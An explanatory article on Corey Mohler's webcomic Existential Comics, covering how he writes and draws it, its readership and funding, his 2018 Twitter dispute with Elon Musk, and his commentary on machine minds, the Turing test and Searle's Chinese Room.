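# Corey Mohler and Existential Comics: the career, the webcomic and its commentary on AI and effective altruism

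## How Mohler started the comic and how he makes it

Corey Mohler is a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, and the author of *Existential Comics*, a webcomic in which famous philosophers meet, argue and take their own ideas too literally. He launched it in December 2013 and has published about one strip a week since then. The tenth-anniversary strip is number 524. Philosophy Now magazine was still printing his work in its June/July 2026 issue. The comic describes its subject as the "inevitable anguish of living a brief life in an absurd world. Also jokes," a description repeated on the web page for his podcast interview, The Panpsycast's *Episode 49 (Part I)*.

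Mohler has no academic training in philosophy. He told the website Critical-Theory in July 2014, when he was 29 and between software jobs, that he had majored in mathematics. In *How to study philosophy as an amateur*, an Existential Comics guide he wrote for readers who kept emailing him for book recommendations, he says he never took a philosophy class in college.

Mohler named the comic after existentialism because he thought that the most important question was how best to live, and that the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre had the best grasp of it. Beside one of his strips, in *Sartrean Freedom*, Mohler (2024) summarizes existentialism as the view that people have no predetermined purpose, are inescapably free, and define themselves by what they do.

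### From serious stories to jokes

Mohler wanted to write something, and he told Critical-Theory that he had cynically concluded that anyone who wanted to be popular online had to put bad cartoons next to the words. He could draw a little, having practised on his Dungeons & Dragons characters in high school, but he had mostly stopped in college and had never worked in a comic style or on a computer. He bought a tablet, learned from Scott McCloud's book on how comics are made, and spent about a year and a half practising and writing before he published anything.

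Mohler planned a mostly serious comic with a few jokes, and the first strip, "The Machine", fits that plan. Bates, in *This Comic Will Make You Wonder What “You” Even Means*, describes its main character as a man who comes to believe that he consists of countless selves, each of which dies when he falls asleep. He steps into a teleporter to begin a new life, decides that no life has a grand meaning, and reproaches his past selves for living only for pleasure. He then makes his own meaning out of steady work, kindness and giving to others, and dies content. Bates reads the strip as exploring first what makes someone the same person over time, and then how to find meaning in life. Sharp (2015), a blogger, had assumed that teleporting a person meant killing him and leaving a copy behind. The strip persuaded him that personal identity depends on the pattern of a mind rather than the body that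 carries it.

Mohler had finished a second serious strip, "The Sniper", before the launch but held it back because its theme was so close to that of "The Machine". By July 2014 he had published 37 strips. Only four were serious, and all four dated from before the launch. He found jokes easier and more fun to make.

Mohler told the American Philosophical Association's blog in December 2016 that he had spent a few years posting "mostly stupid" jokes on Reddit, and that before then neither he nor anyone else had thought he was funny. He considers joke-writing a technical skill, and social media a good place to learn it because writers see at once what works. When he joined Twitter to promote the comic, he wrote about one joke every three days, and they were bad. By late 2016 he was writing three a day.

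### Becoming a popularizer

Mohler writes on the site's question-and-answer page that he started the comic "to pass some time on the slow march towards death". Some summaries say he founded it to popularize philosophy, but in April 2015 he told Rothfeld, in *A Webcomic for Your Existential Angst*, that he had "never exactly set out to popularize philosophy", though he thought he had done so in some ways. He took on that role as the comic gained readers, and by December 2016 he was telling the Blog of the APA that he definitely saw himself as a popularizer, while admitting that he had not thought much about his aims before he began.

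By then he was also thinking about philosophy's opponents. Some were anti-intellectuals who attack science and literature too. Others were scientifically educated people who look down on philosophy as useless. He added the modern atheist movements, whose hostility he found "pretty weird". He replied that most of these critics know very little about what philosophers do, and would see the value of philosophy if they learned some. People who think philosophy is useless won't read an article about it, but they may try a comic, since comics are short and usually funny.

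That argument is about reach and leaves open what the value of philosophy is. Mohler had addressed that question the year before, when he told Rothfeld that most philosophy, like most science, exists because people are curious. If the point of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had been tangible benefit, he said, the money could clearly have done more good elsewhere. So a scientist who dismisses philosophy as useless would have to dismiss a good deal of science for the same reason. Mohler does think that philosophy has a practical side, in politics and in how people decide to live, but he doubts that this is why most people pursue it.

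It is much less clear whether the comic wins over such people. One reader commented under the 2016 interview that in college they would look up Mohler's jokes about an assigned philosopher before doing the reading. Mohler hopes for this effect, but that reader was already studying philosophy. He also doesn't always try to persuade the comic's critics. In the caption to a strip called "The Philosophy Force Five vs the Scientismists", he anticipates complaints that the strip is unfair to the atheist writer Sam Harris and answers them with another insult.

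The new role led Mohler to change the comic's emblem. By the end of 2016 he had replaced a drawing of Sartre, whom he still named as his favourite philosopher in the spring of 2015, with one of Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist who wrote *The Ethics of Ambiguity*. He explained to the Blog of the APA that the characters in his strips are almost all men, because universities long shut women out and so few are in the philosophical canon. He also said that the comic is many readers' first encounter with philosophy, and he wanted its face to show that the subject "isn't just done by old white guys with beards".

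Mohler had also come to think Beauvoir was the best of the existentialists. When asked about the meaning of life in the same interview, he called it a poor question and said nearly everyone gives the same empty answer, that life means whatever you make of it. He preferred to ask "what should we do?", because people always have to decide what to do in a situation but never have to decide what it means. He thought Beauvoir was the only French existentialist bold enough to answer that question, and said a reader can read a hundred pages of Sartre or Albert Camus and find that the point is fairly basic.

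### How a strip comes together

According to his Existential Comics guide, Mohler usually starts work on a comic by watching YouTube lectures, then turns to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (a free online reference work by professional philosophers), then podcasts, and only then the philosopher's own text. The guide also advises trying to understand an idea before criticising it. Mohler observes that people who learn Newton's law of motion assume it is right and try to understand it, rather than objecting that a thrown pie stopped by itself. But when the same people read the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's claim that science is not progressing towards anything in particular, they start refuting him at once. Mohler recommends reading Kuhn the way they read Newton.

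After almost ten years of making the comic, Mohler told the Blog of the APA that he had "a pretty shallow knowledge on most subjects", which was enough for writing jokes. For his books he reads primary texts almost entirely, because he finds commentary boring, but for ancient philosophers he usually settles for lectures and articles. He thinks experts overrate him because they see an obscure joke about their own field and assume he knows the field as well as they do. Ryan North, who writes *Dinosaur Comics*, had described getting emails from people who were sure he held an advanced degree in whatever he had joked about that week. Mohler's modesty seems about right. His guide contains a mistake that a specialist would catch, though it wouldn't spoil a joke. It says that David Hume introduced the gap between "is" and "ought" in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, but the famous passage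 is in the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*.

Mohler then needs a premise, which he considers harder to find than the jokes. He notes ideas on his phone as they occur to him, and most sit there for several weeks before he picks one, so a joke strip is quick to write when he gets to it. He takes readers' suggestions of philosophers but does not use their jokes. He also borrows some premises. The notes to strip no. 35, *World Cup Philosophy*, describe it as a homage to, or perhaps a ripoff of, Monty Python's sketch about a football match between philosophers, and credit a slogan to the video game *Fallout 2*.

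Once Mohler has a premise, he puts philosophers into it and works out what each would say. He finds this the easy part, as long as the philosopher is a good target. The best targets have one or two clear ideas that fit in a sentence and look silly when somebody acts on them. He thinks Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish sceptic, is probably the best by this standard.

The strips rely mainly on three of Hume's ideas. Hume argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees one event follow the other but never sees the first cause the second. He also argued that past cases cannot prove what will happen next (the problem of induction), and that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be (the is/ought gap). Mohler says that someone who lived by these doctrines would be funny even without jokes. The is/ought gap also gives characters a convenient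 excuse in morally awkward situations.

The title of Existential Comics' *Sherlock Hume* gives most of the premise, since a detective infers causes from their effects and Hume doubts that anyone can know a cause. In the joke attached to the image, he pleads that being wrong about every other case doesn't mean he is wrong about this one. Such a record would normally be an excellent reason to expect another failure, but a thorough sceptic about induction can dismiss it. Strip no. 568 has a different joke based on the same material. Immanuel Kant said that reading Hume woke him from his "dogmatic slumber", and the caption is about whether Hume really woke him or it was just a coincidence.

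The comedy needs a strong version of Hume's view. In the interview, Mohler imagined a person who believes that causation doesn't exist, but the text under "Sherlock Hume" says more carefully that Hume doubted whether we could know about it. That paragraph, which discusses billiard balls, also appears word for word under *Rebel Without a Constant Conjunction*, so Mohler reuses his explanations as well as his jokes. He simplifies other philosophers too. In *Philosophy Tech Support*, Sartre stands for the claim that people who say they have "no choice" are denying their freedom, and Martin Heidegger for the complaint that technology distracts us from living authentically. Ludwig Wittgenstein is harder to simplify. Mohler almost always likes his own Wittgenstein strips, but they do badly on social media every time. He suspects this may be because they rely on the audience having read Wittgenstein.

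Drawing takes up most of the time Mohler spends on the comic. He works at home, entirely on the computer, using the image editor GIMP and other free software (programs that users may run, study, change and share). He estimated that each page took around eight hours, and he usually drew two pages a week on top of any job. He remarked that the stick figures of the webcomic *xkcd* were probably the right idea. He keeps the layouts plain and lets small mistakes stand. When he accidentally put Gottfried Leibniz in a French jersey in the World Cup strip, he declared the character to be Voltaire.

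### Panels, caption joke and author's note

A published strip has up to three parts: the drawn panels, a caption joke of a line or two attached to the image, and, under many strips, a note in which Mohler explains the references. Some of these parts are better evidence of what he thinks than others.

"Simone Weil vs the Existentialists", which has a transcript on the Existential Comics site, shows Sartre, Beauvoir and Camus at dinner with wine, cheese and duck. Weil, a philosopher who has taken a job in a car factory to learn how workers suffer, declines to join them. She has to go to a march and then her shift, and she won't eat fancy cheese while others go hungry. After she leaves, they agree that she truly lives by her ideals. Following an awkward pause, Sartre says that she is also super annoying, and the other two are relieved.

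Readers can't tell from that dialogue alone what Mohler thinks of Weil or the diners. Beauvoir, the comic's emblem, joins in the sneering. Mohler warns on his question-and-answer page that even the characters in his serious strips "do not represent my views, per se".

Caption jokes are harder to interpret because some of them sound like the author. The caption to the Weil strip is in the characters' voice, with the diners protesting that perhaps it is authentic to sacrifice nothing for your beliefs. But in the caption to Existential Comics' *Immanuel Kant*, strip no. 39, Mohler says in his own voice that Hume laughed maniacally the whole time he was writing the *Enquiry*. Another caption joke, in the Existential Comics archive, is that half the work on strip no. 23 went into Beauvoir's hair. That may be roughly true, but the joke isn't reliable evidence for it. Captions can also differ sharply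 from the notes below the strips. In the caption to the tenth-anniversary strip of Existential Comics, Mohler says he has accomplished mostly nothing, while in the note he thanks his readers and says he would probably have quit without his paying supporters.

In the author's notes, Mohler explains the philosophy in his own voice, and mostly plainly. Under strip no. 39, he names the two problems from Hume that the strip involves, says that much of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* was a response to Hume, and refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia for the rest. He jokes in the notes too (in the World Cup notes, he writes that Michel Foucault was best known for criticizing power structures and for hyphenating words), but the jokes are easy to spot. The more serious limitation is that when Mohler writes a note on Hume, he generally reports Hume's views without saying whether he agrees with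 them.

Mohler has fewer philosophical commitments than the comic's tone suggests, and he holds them more loosely. On the question-and-answer page, he denies being a nihilist, calls the case for moral anti-realism (the view that there are no objective moral facts) fairly strong, and recommends Beauvoir's *Ethics of Ambiguity* to anyone who wants an existentialist ethics. He writes that on most other philosophical questions he tends to sympathize with whatever he read last.

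## How the comic found readers, income and a public voice

Mohler didn't expect many people to read a philosophy webcomic. He saw dozens of popular comics about science and technology but hardly any about philosophy, and figured there was a good reason for that. In July 2014, seven months after the launch, he told Critical-Theory that around 100,000 different people visited the site each week, and many more when a strip did well. In April 2015 he told Rothfeld that the site had drawn over five million unique visitors in total. In December 2016 the Blog of the APA introduced him as the author of 161 strips with 121 philosophers as characters, and put the site's traffic at well over a million views a month.

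It is hard to tell from these figures how fast the readership grew, because a count of unique visitors includes each person once, while a count of views includes every page they open. If the 100,000 weekly visitors of 2014 looked at two or three strips each, the site already had about a million views a month that year, and the 2016 figure would show little growth. The 2014 and 2015 figures are Mohler's own. The Blog of the APA gives no source for the 2016 figure. The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast (2018) gives the same figure in nearly the same words two years later, so that probably isn't a new measurement.

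The strip counts are more reliable because Mohler numbers his strips, so anyone can check them. He published the 500th strip and the tenth-anniversary strip in 2023, and the numbering passed 640 in 2026.

### What readers shared

The comic had some readers from the start, and "The Adventures of Fallacy Man" brought in more. Then Mohler drew "The Germans Play Monopoly", built around the idea of Karl Marx flipping the board. He had searched online beforehand, sure that somebody had already made the joke, but apparently nobody had. By his account, the Monopoly strip was about a hundred times more popular than anything else he had made. The site had almost a million visitors in one day, which overloaded his server, and the comic's Facebook page went from 2,000 likes to about 12,000.

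"World Cup Philosophy" came very close behind. It was no. 35 of the 37 strips published by mid-July 2014, so it must have appeared during or very near that summer's World Cup. The two were still his most popular strips in December 2016, and by then he had published more than four times as many strips.

Both have a premise that is funny even to readers who know no philosophy. Most people can see why a communist might get angry at a board game about collecting rent. The Wittgenstein strips, which do badly on social media, lack that kind of premise. Mohler named three of them to the Blog of the APA ("Philosophical Investigations", "Wittgenstein's Monster" and "Robbery at the Wittgenstein Bank") and said he would keep making them anyway. He added that "The Most Dangerous Language Game" was probably coming.

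His own favourite at the time may have been "Terminator: The Simone de Beauvoir Chronicles", which wasn't popular either. That didn't surprise him, since it was long, weird and not very funny. He was surprised that "Sexy Vampires and Existential Philosophy" wasn't popular, because he had thought everyone would love it.

The site's archive page, which sorts strips by popularity, is no help in checking any of this. Mohler enters each ranking before he publishes the strip and seldom corrects it, so most of the newer strips are ranked by how popular he expected them to be. He told the Blog of the APA that the list was "95% made up", but that the top few places were pretty accurate.

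Mohler wants most of his strips to be as popular as possible. When the subject is obscure, he mainly hopes to please the people who know it. For example, he wants Stoics to like a strip about Stoicism. With the serious strips, he wants a few people to understand what he was trying to express, and he said that this had nearly always happened.

### How the strips travel

Mohler makes it easy for others to share his work. On his question-and-answer page, he lets any website repost a strip if it links back and credits him. Print publications have to email him first, but he says the terms will mostly be the same. He offers translators his original image files and publishes their translations on his site. But he won't promote other people's work on the comic's Facebook page or swap links, and he would consider trading guest strips only with a comic he liked that was about as popular as his.

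Professional philosophers also helped the comic find readers. Mohler told Critical-Theory that Brian Leiter and Graham Oppy had shared it, and that he was still waiting for David Chalmers to add it to his list of philosophical humour.

On Twitter, Mohler announced strips with a title, a link to the site and an image. Priyah (2020), in *‘Existential Comics’ Deliver Philosophy With Humor In Witty, Relatable Jokes*, reproduced six of these announcements from February 2019 to February 2020, all posted on Mondays. Between announcements he posted jokes, and at his late-2016 rate of three a day, followers got about twenty for each new strip. People could have followed the account for the jokes without ever clicking a link to the comic.

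Mohler now sends readers to Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter. On the page for Existential Comics' *500th Comic*, he asks them to follow him there, and a button advertises "the jokes too stupid to even make comics out of". The buttons under his strips are for Bluesky, Facebook, Reddit and RSS (a format for following a site's updates), but not Twitter. He may have added them to older strips later, so they are poor evidence of when he switched.

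### Who pays for it

In 2014 Mohler planned to sell merchandise soon, because "that's apparently how webcomics make all their money", but in the end he relied on contributions from readers. Most of his appeals have been for Patreon, where fans make regular payments to an artist. By December 2016 patrons who paid $10 a month could officially suggest philosophers for the comic, and Mohler drew one of these suggestions each month. He still considered requests from people who paid nothing, but patrons' suggestions had a better chance of being chosen. He also takes contributions through Ko-fi, a similar site best known for small one-off payments.

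In the note to the 500th strip, Mohler says that he was able to continue for almost ten years largely because of his patrons. Under the ten-year strip, he says that he would probably have quit without them. He adds that he had always wanted to save a terrible pun on "Kant" and "can't" for the very last strip, and that the anniversary would have been a good day to stop, but the patrons insisted on keeping philosophy comedy alive.

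Mohler's claim is believable, since each strip took him roughly sixteen hours and he was giving away a lot of work every week. But it comes from a thank-you note, where it is natural to exaggerate, and he doesn't say how much the patrons pay.

In the note to the 500th strip, Mohler expresses gratitude and writes that one of his strongest beliefs is that humanity must always keep a strong philosophical tradition alive and never become content that it understands everything it needs to. He sums this up as "Socrates must never die." This is a much firmer statement of purpose than he gave in the early interviews.

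### Magazine, book and podcast

Mohler's strips have also appeared in print. Philosophy Now, a magazine for general readers, ran one in issue 112 (February/March 2016) and another in issue 117 at the end of that year. It then printed nothing by him until issue 151 (August/September 2022). The magazine lists his strips in 13 of the 24 issues from 151 to 174 (June/July 2026), and the latest two are about Kant.

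At least some of the strips in Philosophy Now are older work. Mohler had posted "Why Do Philosophy?" on Twitter in February 2020, and the magazine printed it with a 2023 copyright line. The magazine has sometimes kept his explanations too. A note beneath one strip, like those he writes online, explains that the Epicureans were hedonists but mostly sought a simple, tranquil life without pain or worry. The magazine's credit line also tells readers that he posts a new strip on his site each week.

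A book took longer. In July 2014 Mohler wanted to publish a collection but thought he didn't have enough strips to fill one. In December 2016 he said one was coming "at some point", but that he always dragged his feet and couldn't give a date. A Spanish collection, *Cómics existenciales*, appeared the next year. According to the catalogue site comicbooks.com, the publisher Stirner issued it in October 2017 at 32 euros, with Mohler as artist and cover artist. The site lists only one volume in the series. An archived Wikipedia article on the comic also cites a piece by Déborah García in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, from 24 November 2017, whose headline announced the arrival of the comic that is sweeping the internet.

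He seems never to have finished an English collection. His notes to the 500th and ten-year strips would have been obvious places to advertise one, but in both he mentions only his online supporters.

Mohler also discussed the comic in a two-part interview, which the Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast released in October 2018. The first part covers the ideas behind the comic, and the second has further discussion and questions from listeners.

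### The argument with Elon Musk

Mohler told the Blog of the APA in 2016 that he got very little abuse online, though early insults to the comic had hurt more than he expected. His advice to anyone facing abuse was "don't ever engage". In May 2018 he insulted someone himself, and that person replied.

Mohler wrote on Twitter that the funniest thing about libertarians worshipping Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was that Musk is "basically the villain from 'Atlas Shrugged'". Mohler said that Musk owed his whole fortune to public subsidies, government contracts and wildly inflated production claims that drove up the price of his companies' shares.

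In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a favourite of many libertarians, heroic industrialists struggle against people who live off their work. In the note to Existential Comics' *Marxist Business Consulting*, Mohler mocks Rand for dividing society into "producers" and "moochers", and guesses that the moochers might be people who get government subsidies. He admits he remembers little else about the book. The tweet uses the same division against Musk's admirers, since Musk would be a moocher by the standard of their favourite novel.

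Musk replied, and Salon's *Why is Elon Musk so bad at Twitter?* (2018) reproduces most of the exchange. Musk said that Tesla's big competitors had much greater access to government incentives, so Tesla had prospered in spite of subsidies. He added that its market capitalization (the total value of its shares) had risen while incentives for electric cars declined. Mohler answered that the government had invested far more in Tesla and SpaceX than Musk had, yet held no voting shares. He linked a *Los Angeles Times* article that put the subsidies to Musk's companies at $4.9 billion. Musk called the article propaganda and said that even if the figure were true, the two companies together were worth $80 billion. He asked where the other $75 billion had come from, and added an insult. Mohler replied that market capitalization isn't the amount anyone invested, and that if the government's half a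 billion dollars had bought shares, the public would own part of that value. Musk called him a chimp and blocked him.

Mohler was right about market capitalization. A company's shares can be worth many times what its backers put in, so we can't tell from the missing $75 billion who those backers were. But his own argument shifted. He first said that Musk made all his money from subsidies, contracts and hype, and one reply later he called subsidies "a drop in the bucket" next to public investment, while linking to an article about subsidies. The half a billion was presumably the $465 million federal loan that Tesla took out in 2010 and repaid in 2013, and lenders don't normally get voting shares. Salon was impressed by Mohler's knowledge of Tesla, but its article is openly hostile to Musk and describes the company as on the verge of bankruptcy, which it went on to avoid.

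The story spread partly because of the timing. Mohler told Salon that Musk had been replying to him "literally in the middle of a rocket launch", which the archived Wikipedia article identifies as a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch. *In May, A Portland Comic Creator Got In a Twitter Beef* (Middleton, 2018) covered the exchange for the Portland newspaper *Willamette Week*, which named the exchange the city's best Twitter beef of the year. The article ends with the earlier insult, "ass" followed by a top hat emoji, rather than the chimp.

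By July the original tweet had over 9,000 likes and 1,700 retweets. Mohler told Salon that the argument and his recap of it had appeared on users' screens 1.5 million times and brought him 5,000 new followers. That was a modest increase for an account that already had about 205,000, but Musk, with almost 22 million, had even less to gain. Mohler thought people like Musk didn't understand that replying to someone like Mohler only helps him. He told Middleton that Musk was "addicted to his cult of personality" and seemed stuck forever as a high school nerd.

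His one regret was that he hadn't considered that he might get a reply, or he would have had better tweets ready. By 24 June 2018, according to the archived Wikipedia article, he had also published a strip about the incident, called "Elon Musk: Greatest Man Alive".

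## What Mohler has written about machine minds

Machine minds have featured in Existential Comics since its first months, when Mohler published strip no. 15, *Turing Test*. In the author's note, he explains that a person puts written questions to a machine, and if the person can't tell its answers from a human's, the machine counts as intelligent. He adds that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, never claimed it would show whether a machine was conscious, "but some people believe that anyway".

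Mohler is right about that, though Turing was less neutral on consciousness than the note suggests. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He didn't think anyone had to solve the mysteries of consciousness first. But when a critic objected that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything, Turing replied that we can't observe other people's feelings either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks. He expected most people to assume the same of a machine that answered well enough.

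### Zombies, thermostats and *The Matrix*

Mohler's early notes on consciousness mostly report what other philosophers believe. In the note to no. 59, *David Chalmers and the Panpsychists*, he explains that David Chalmers thinks objective facts alone can't explain consciousness, and takes seriously the idea that everything has some consciousness. Mohler writes that Daniel Dennett, who looks grumpy in the comic's audience, thinks consciousness emerges from feedback mechanisms in the brain, much as traffic emerges from cars. He says Dennett is also open to consciousness in non-biological systems with such mechanisms, such as thermostats. Mohler seems to have confused Dennett with Chalmers, who seriously asked what it might be like to be a thermostat. Dennett argued that we can usefully describe a thermostat as having beliefs.

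The same two men appear as zombies in *Philosophy Humans*, Existential Comics no. 67. A philosophical zombie is an imagined creature that behaves exactly like a human but isn't conscious. Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of such a creature, consciousness can't be purely physical. Dennett thinks the thought experiment is incoherent because anything that functions exactly like a person has a mind. In the caption, Mohler jokingly asks whether a machine that ate enough brains of people who understood Chinese would understand Chinese.

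That joke is about a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, who later got his own strip, no. 332, *John Searle Enters the Matrix*. According to Mohler's note to the strip, the *New York Times* asked Searle to write about *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep people in a shared computer-generated dream. Searle wrote back that the film was incoherent, and the newspaper never published the article. Mohler traces the complaint to naive realism, the belief that we experience reality directly. If that belief is true, he says, Searle is right, because a dream would be cut off from the real world and people couldn't interact in it.

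Mohler disagrees with Searle here and offers the online game *World of Warcraft* as a counterexample. Each player experiences the game separately while a central computer keeps track of the world they share, and most people find nothing incoherent in that. He concludes that Searle went wrong because he never played it. The example answers the worry about interaction well, but it is a weaker objection to naive realism, since a naive realist can say that the players directly see real screens.

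Mohler returned to zombies in no. 369, where a team of philosophers has to tell the real Immanuel Kant from a zombie copy. Their hero, Captain Metaphysics, punches both. One complains that it hurts, so the captain declares him the real Kant, and everyone joins in beating him up, delighted to have found a way to detect consciousness. The joke in the caption is that the zombie might only be pretending. By definition, a zombie would complain exactly as much as Kant, so neither punching nor questioning them can show which one is conscious.

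### A test for passing as a machine

In 2023 Mohler published a conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT beneath Existential Comics no. 497, *Reverse Turing Test*. He had asked it to test whether a human could pass as a machine, and it gave him five questions, about disk space, network latency, active processes, temperature and the system time. Mohler gave the disk usage as 72 MB, said he could not confirm the latency, answered the question about processes with "processes not found, BEEP", and gave the temperature as 72 degrees and the system time as "today".

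ChatGPT called Mohler's answers concise and consistent with machine communication. Mohler says he "easily passed", but ChatGPT told him only that he "may have" passed and that the test wasn't foolproof. He signed off by calling ChatGPT a stupid computer.

This could not work as a test, because the judge was not kept from knowing that the subject was human and had nobody to compare him with. The questions also reflect an odd idea of a machine. They would suit an old computer terminal or a film robot, and ChatGPT itself would have had trouble answering most of them. Still, the exchange is fair evidence that the ChatGPT of 2023 was easy to fool, and Mohler later made a similar complaint about chatbots, this time seriously.

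### The Chinese Room

In the caption under Existential Comics no. 626, *Philosophy vs the Terminator*, Mohler jokes about captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, often by asking visitors to pick out photographs of things like bridges. He says that because people's answers also teach computers to recognize bridges, we are training the Terminator to get past our locks. The strip appeared in about late 2025, judging by his rate of one a week.

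The author's note is Mohler's longest discussion of whether a machine could have a mind. He begins by calling modern generative AI "sort of John Searle's Chinese Room come to life".

Searle published the Chinese room argument in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". *Chinese rooms, wasps, slime molds, and the problem of other minds*, on ericwbailey.design, starts its version with something like a chatbot. The program takes in Chinese characters, follows its rules, and produces other Chinese characters. A Chinese speaker who reads them believes another Chinese speaker wrote them, so the program passes the Turing test.

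Searle then imagines himself in the computer's place. He knows no Chinese, but he sits in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. He matches them by shape alone. Logos con carne's *The Giant File Room* (2019) calls the person in the room "the world's most unfortunate file clerk". If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside get fluent answers, yet Searle doesn't understand any of the conversation. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that running the program isn't enough to make anyone or anything understand Chinese.

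Mohler summarizes this in Searle's terms. The machine manipulates syntax (the form of the symbols and the rules for combining them) but doesn't grasp semantics (what the symbols mean). It also lacks consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something, as thoughts are).

Searle aimed the argument at a position he called strong AI. DeBellis (2023), writing in Philosophy Now, which also prints Mohler's strips, called this target mostly a straw man, arguing that the vast majority of AI researchers have never held the claims Searle attributed to them. DeBellis allows that Searle might instead target the narrower claim that any system able to pass the Turing test understands human language. Mohler's note is about roughly that claim, so the objection does little to weaken his point.

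### Putnam's answer

Mohler pits Searle against Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher who did most to launch functionalism in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that whatever performs all the functions of a mind is a mind. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by damage to the body and in turn causes distress, wincing and attempts to get away. A human brain can be in that state, and so can an octopus's very different brain. So could a computer, if its parts were related in the right way.

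As Mohler explains it, functionalists think that anything that performs the same functions as a conscious mind is also conscious. If the Chinese Room is functionally indistinguishable from a human brain, then the room understandsChinese, even though the man inside it doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can reply that his head would then contain a second mind that did understand it. At this point, each side is mostly relying on intuitions that the other doesn't share.

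Putnam is an imperfect spokesman for functionalism because he later gave it up, most fully in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. One of his reasons was that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Two people could have identical brains, but if what they called "water" were chemically different, they would be thinking about different things. The organization of a brain or a computer therefore can't alone determine what its thoughts mean. Putnam also argued that on a loose enough definition of running a program, any ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind, which would make having the right program trivial. Mohler mentions none of this, and his phrase "people like Hilary Putnam" fits Dennett better.

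### Mohler's verdict on chatbots

Mohler says that chatbots can pass simple Turing tests but "fall apart very quickly under real scrutiny". He doesn't claim that generative AI has refuted the functionalists. This is a fair defence of functionalism, because functionalists attribute a mind only to a machine that does everything a mind does, so they needn't attribute one to a chatbot that fails under scrutiny.

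He then adds that they fall apart "precisely because they lack the things Searle suggested", which is harder to reconcile with Searle's argument. The answers in the Chinese Room have to be perfect, because the argument is supposed to show that a machine could say all the right things without understanding any of them. If a lack of understanding always led to bad answers, the people outside the room would notice, and the scenario Searle describes would be impossible.

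Mohler's version is therefore easier to test and refute than Searle's. Searle wouldn't have to change his mind however much chatbots improved. But if chatbots fail because they don't understand, as Mohler's version holds, then each failure that disappears is some evidence that they do understand, or at least that they didn't need understanding to avoid that failure.

His concession about simple tests was correct when he wrote it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had run a controlled version of Turing's game and reported it in 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, interrogators chose it 73% of the time. Without those instructions,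 they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Mohler probably wouldn't count five minutes with a student or a paid volunteer, much of it small talk, as real scrutiny. The experiment doesn't refute him, and an expert with a whole afternoon would surely do better. But an expert might catch a chatbot for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as answering too fast or knowing too much. Turing foresaw this in 1950 and suggested that the machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The effect of the character instructions also suggests that detection can depend on something other than understanding, since they changed how GPT-4.5 presented itself but not its abilities.

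Mohler's description of chatbots is now outdated on the question of whether they fail at tasks that require thought. He ends the note by saying that human thought evidently involves more than "a statistical guess at what other people might have said". That phrase fits the first stage of a chatbot's training, in which developers have a model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. It fits the later stages much less well, because developers then give the model problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, check its answers automatically, and reinforce whatever led to the right ones. The model still generates words by probability, but those probabilities now depend on what led to correct answers as well as on what people tend to say.

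In 2026 AI models proved mathematical results that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. Nobody had given those proofs before, so they are hard to explain as guesses at what other people might have said. They would not have changed Searle's mind, because a proof that a computer can check is almost purely symbol manipulation. They are a bigger problem for Mohler's argument, because he had tied the models' lack of understanding to poor performance.

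Some cases still fit his description perfectly. Google's Gemini model wrote PulseAugur's summary of strip no. 652, *Existential Comics explores AI's impact on human philosophy*, apparently from a single post on the social network Mastodon. The post contained a link, a few words of description and some hashtags, one of them "sartre". Gemini described the comic as drawing on philosophers like Sartre to question the nature of consciousness. That is a very good guess at what somebody might say about an Existential Comics strip on AI, and it may be right.

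Mohler could drop the point about failures and rely on the other part of Searle's view, which he also reports. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness biologically, and that we need to know how they do it before trying to build a machine that does the same. Mohler says no existing hardware is even an attempt at this, because nobody knows what it would have to do. Better chatbots would not undermine that position. But it would not settle the original dispute, since functionalists deny that the hardware matters and Mohler gives no argument against them.

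### People who think like chatbots

A few months later, in about the spring of 2026, Mohler complained in the note to Existential Comics no. 644, *Intelligent Life of Earth*, that there had been too much talk about whether chatbots can think like humans and too little about how much humans think like chatbots. He wrote that most people, most of the time, operate more or less like the machines, "including you, the brave reader, and me, the wise writer". He argued that we get almost all our knowledge by repeating what others have said, and that the more often we hear something, the truer it seems. As evidence, he cited the success of propaganda and the fact that you can predict a person's ideas very well from where and when they lived.

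He thinks some rich people have understood this. He says they have put money and effort into buying social media sites to get certain things repeated more often and "train us like they train A.I. chatbots". He doesn't name anyone, but Elon Musk, who blocked him on Twitter in 2018, bought the site in 2022.

Mohler's remedy is for humans to use consciousness, the one thing he says they have and machines lack. By this he means being conscious of our ideas, where we got them, and whether we actually understand them. He supposes that this is the philosopher's role and that ideally everyone would do a little of it, though it is a lot of work. He closes with a much-repeated line about how rarely people think, which he credits to George Bernard Shaw without citing a source.

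The picture of human thinking is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for borrowing ideas. Accepting the boiling point of nitrogen from a chemistry textbook is reasonable in a way that believing a rumour because it is everywhere is not, though both involve repeating what other people have said. Mohler relies on the reasonable kind of borrowing in his guide for amateur philosophers, where he directs readers to lectures and an encyclopedia before the original texts. Asking where an idea came from, as he recommends, is a sensible way to tell the two apart.

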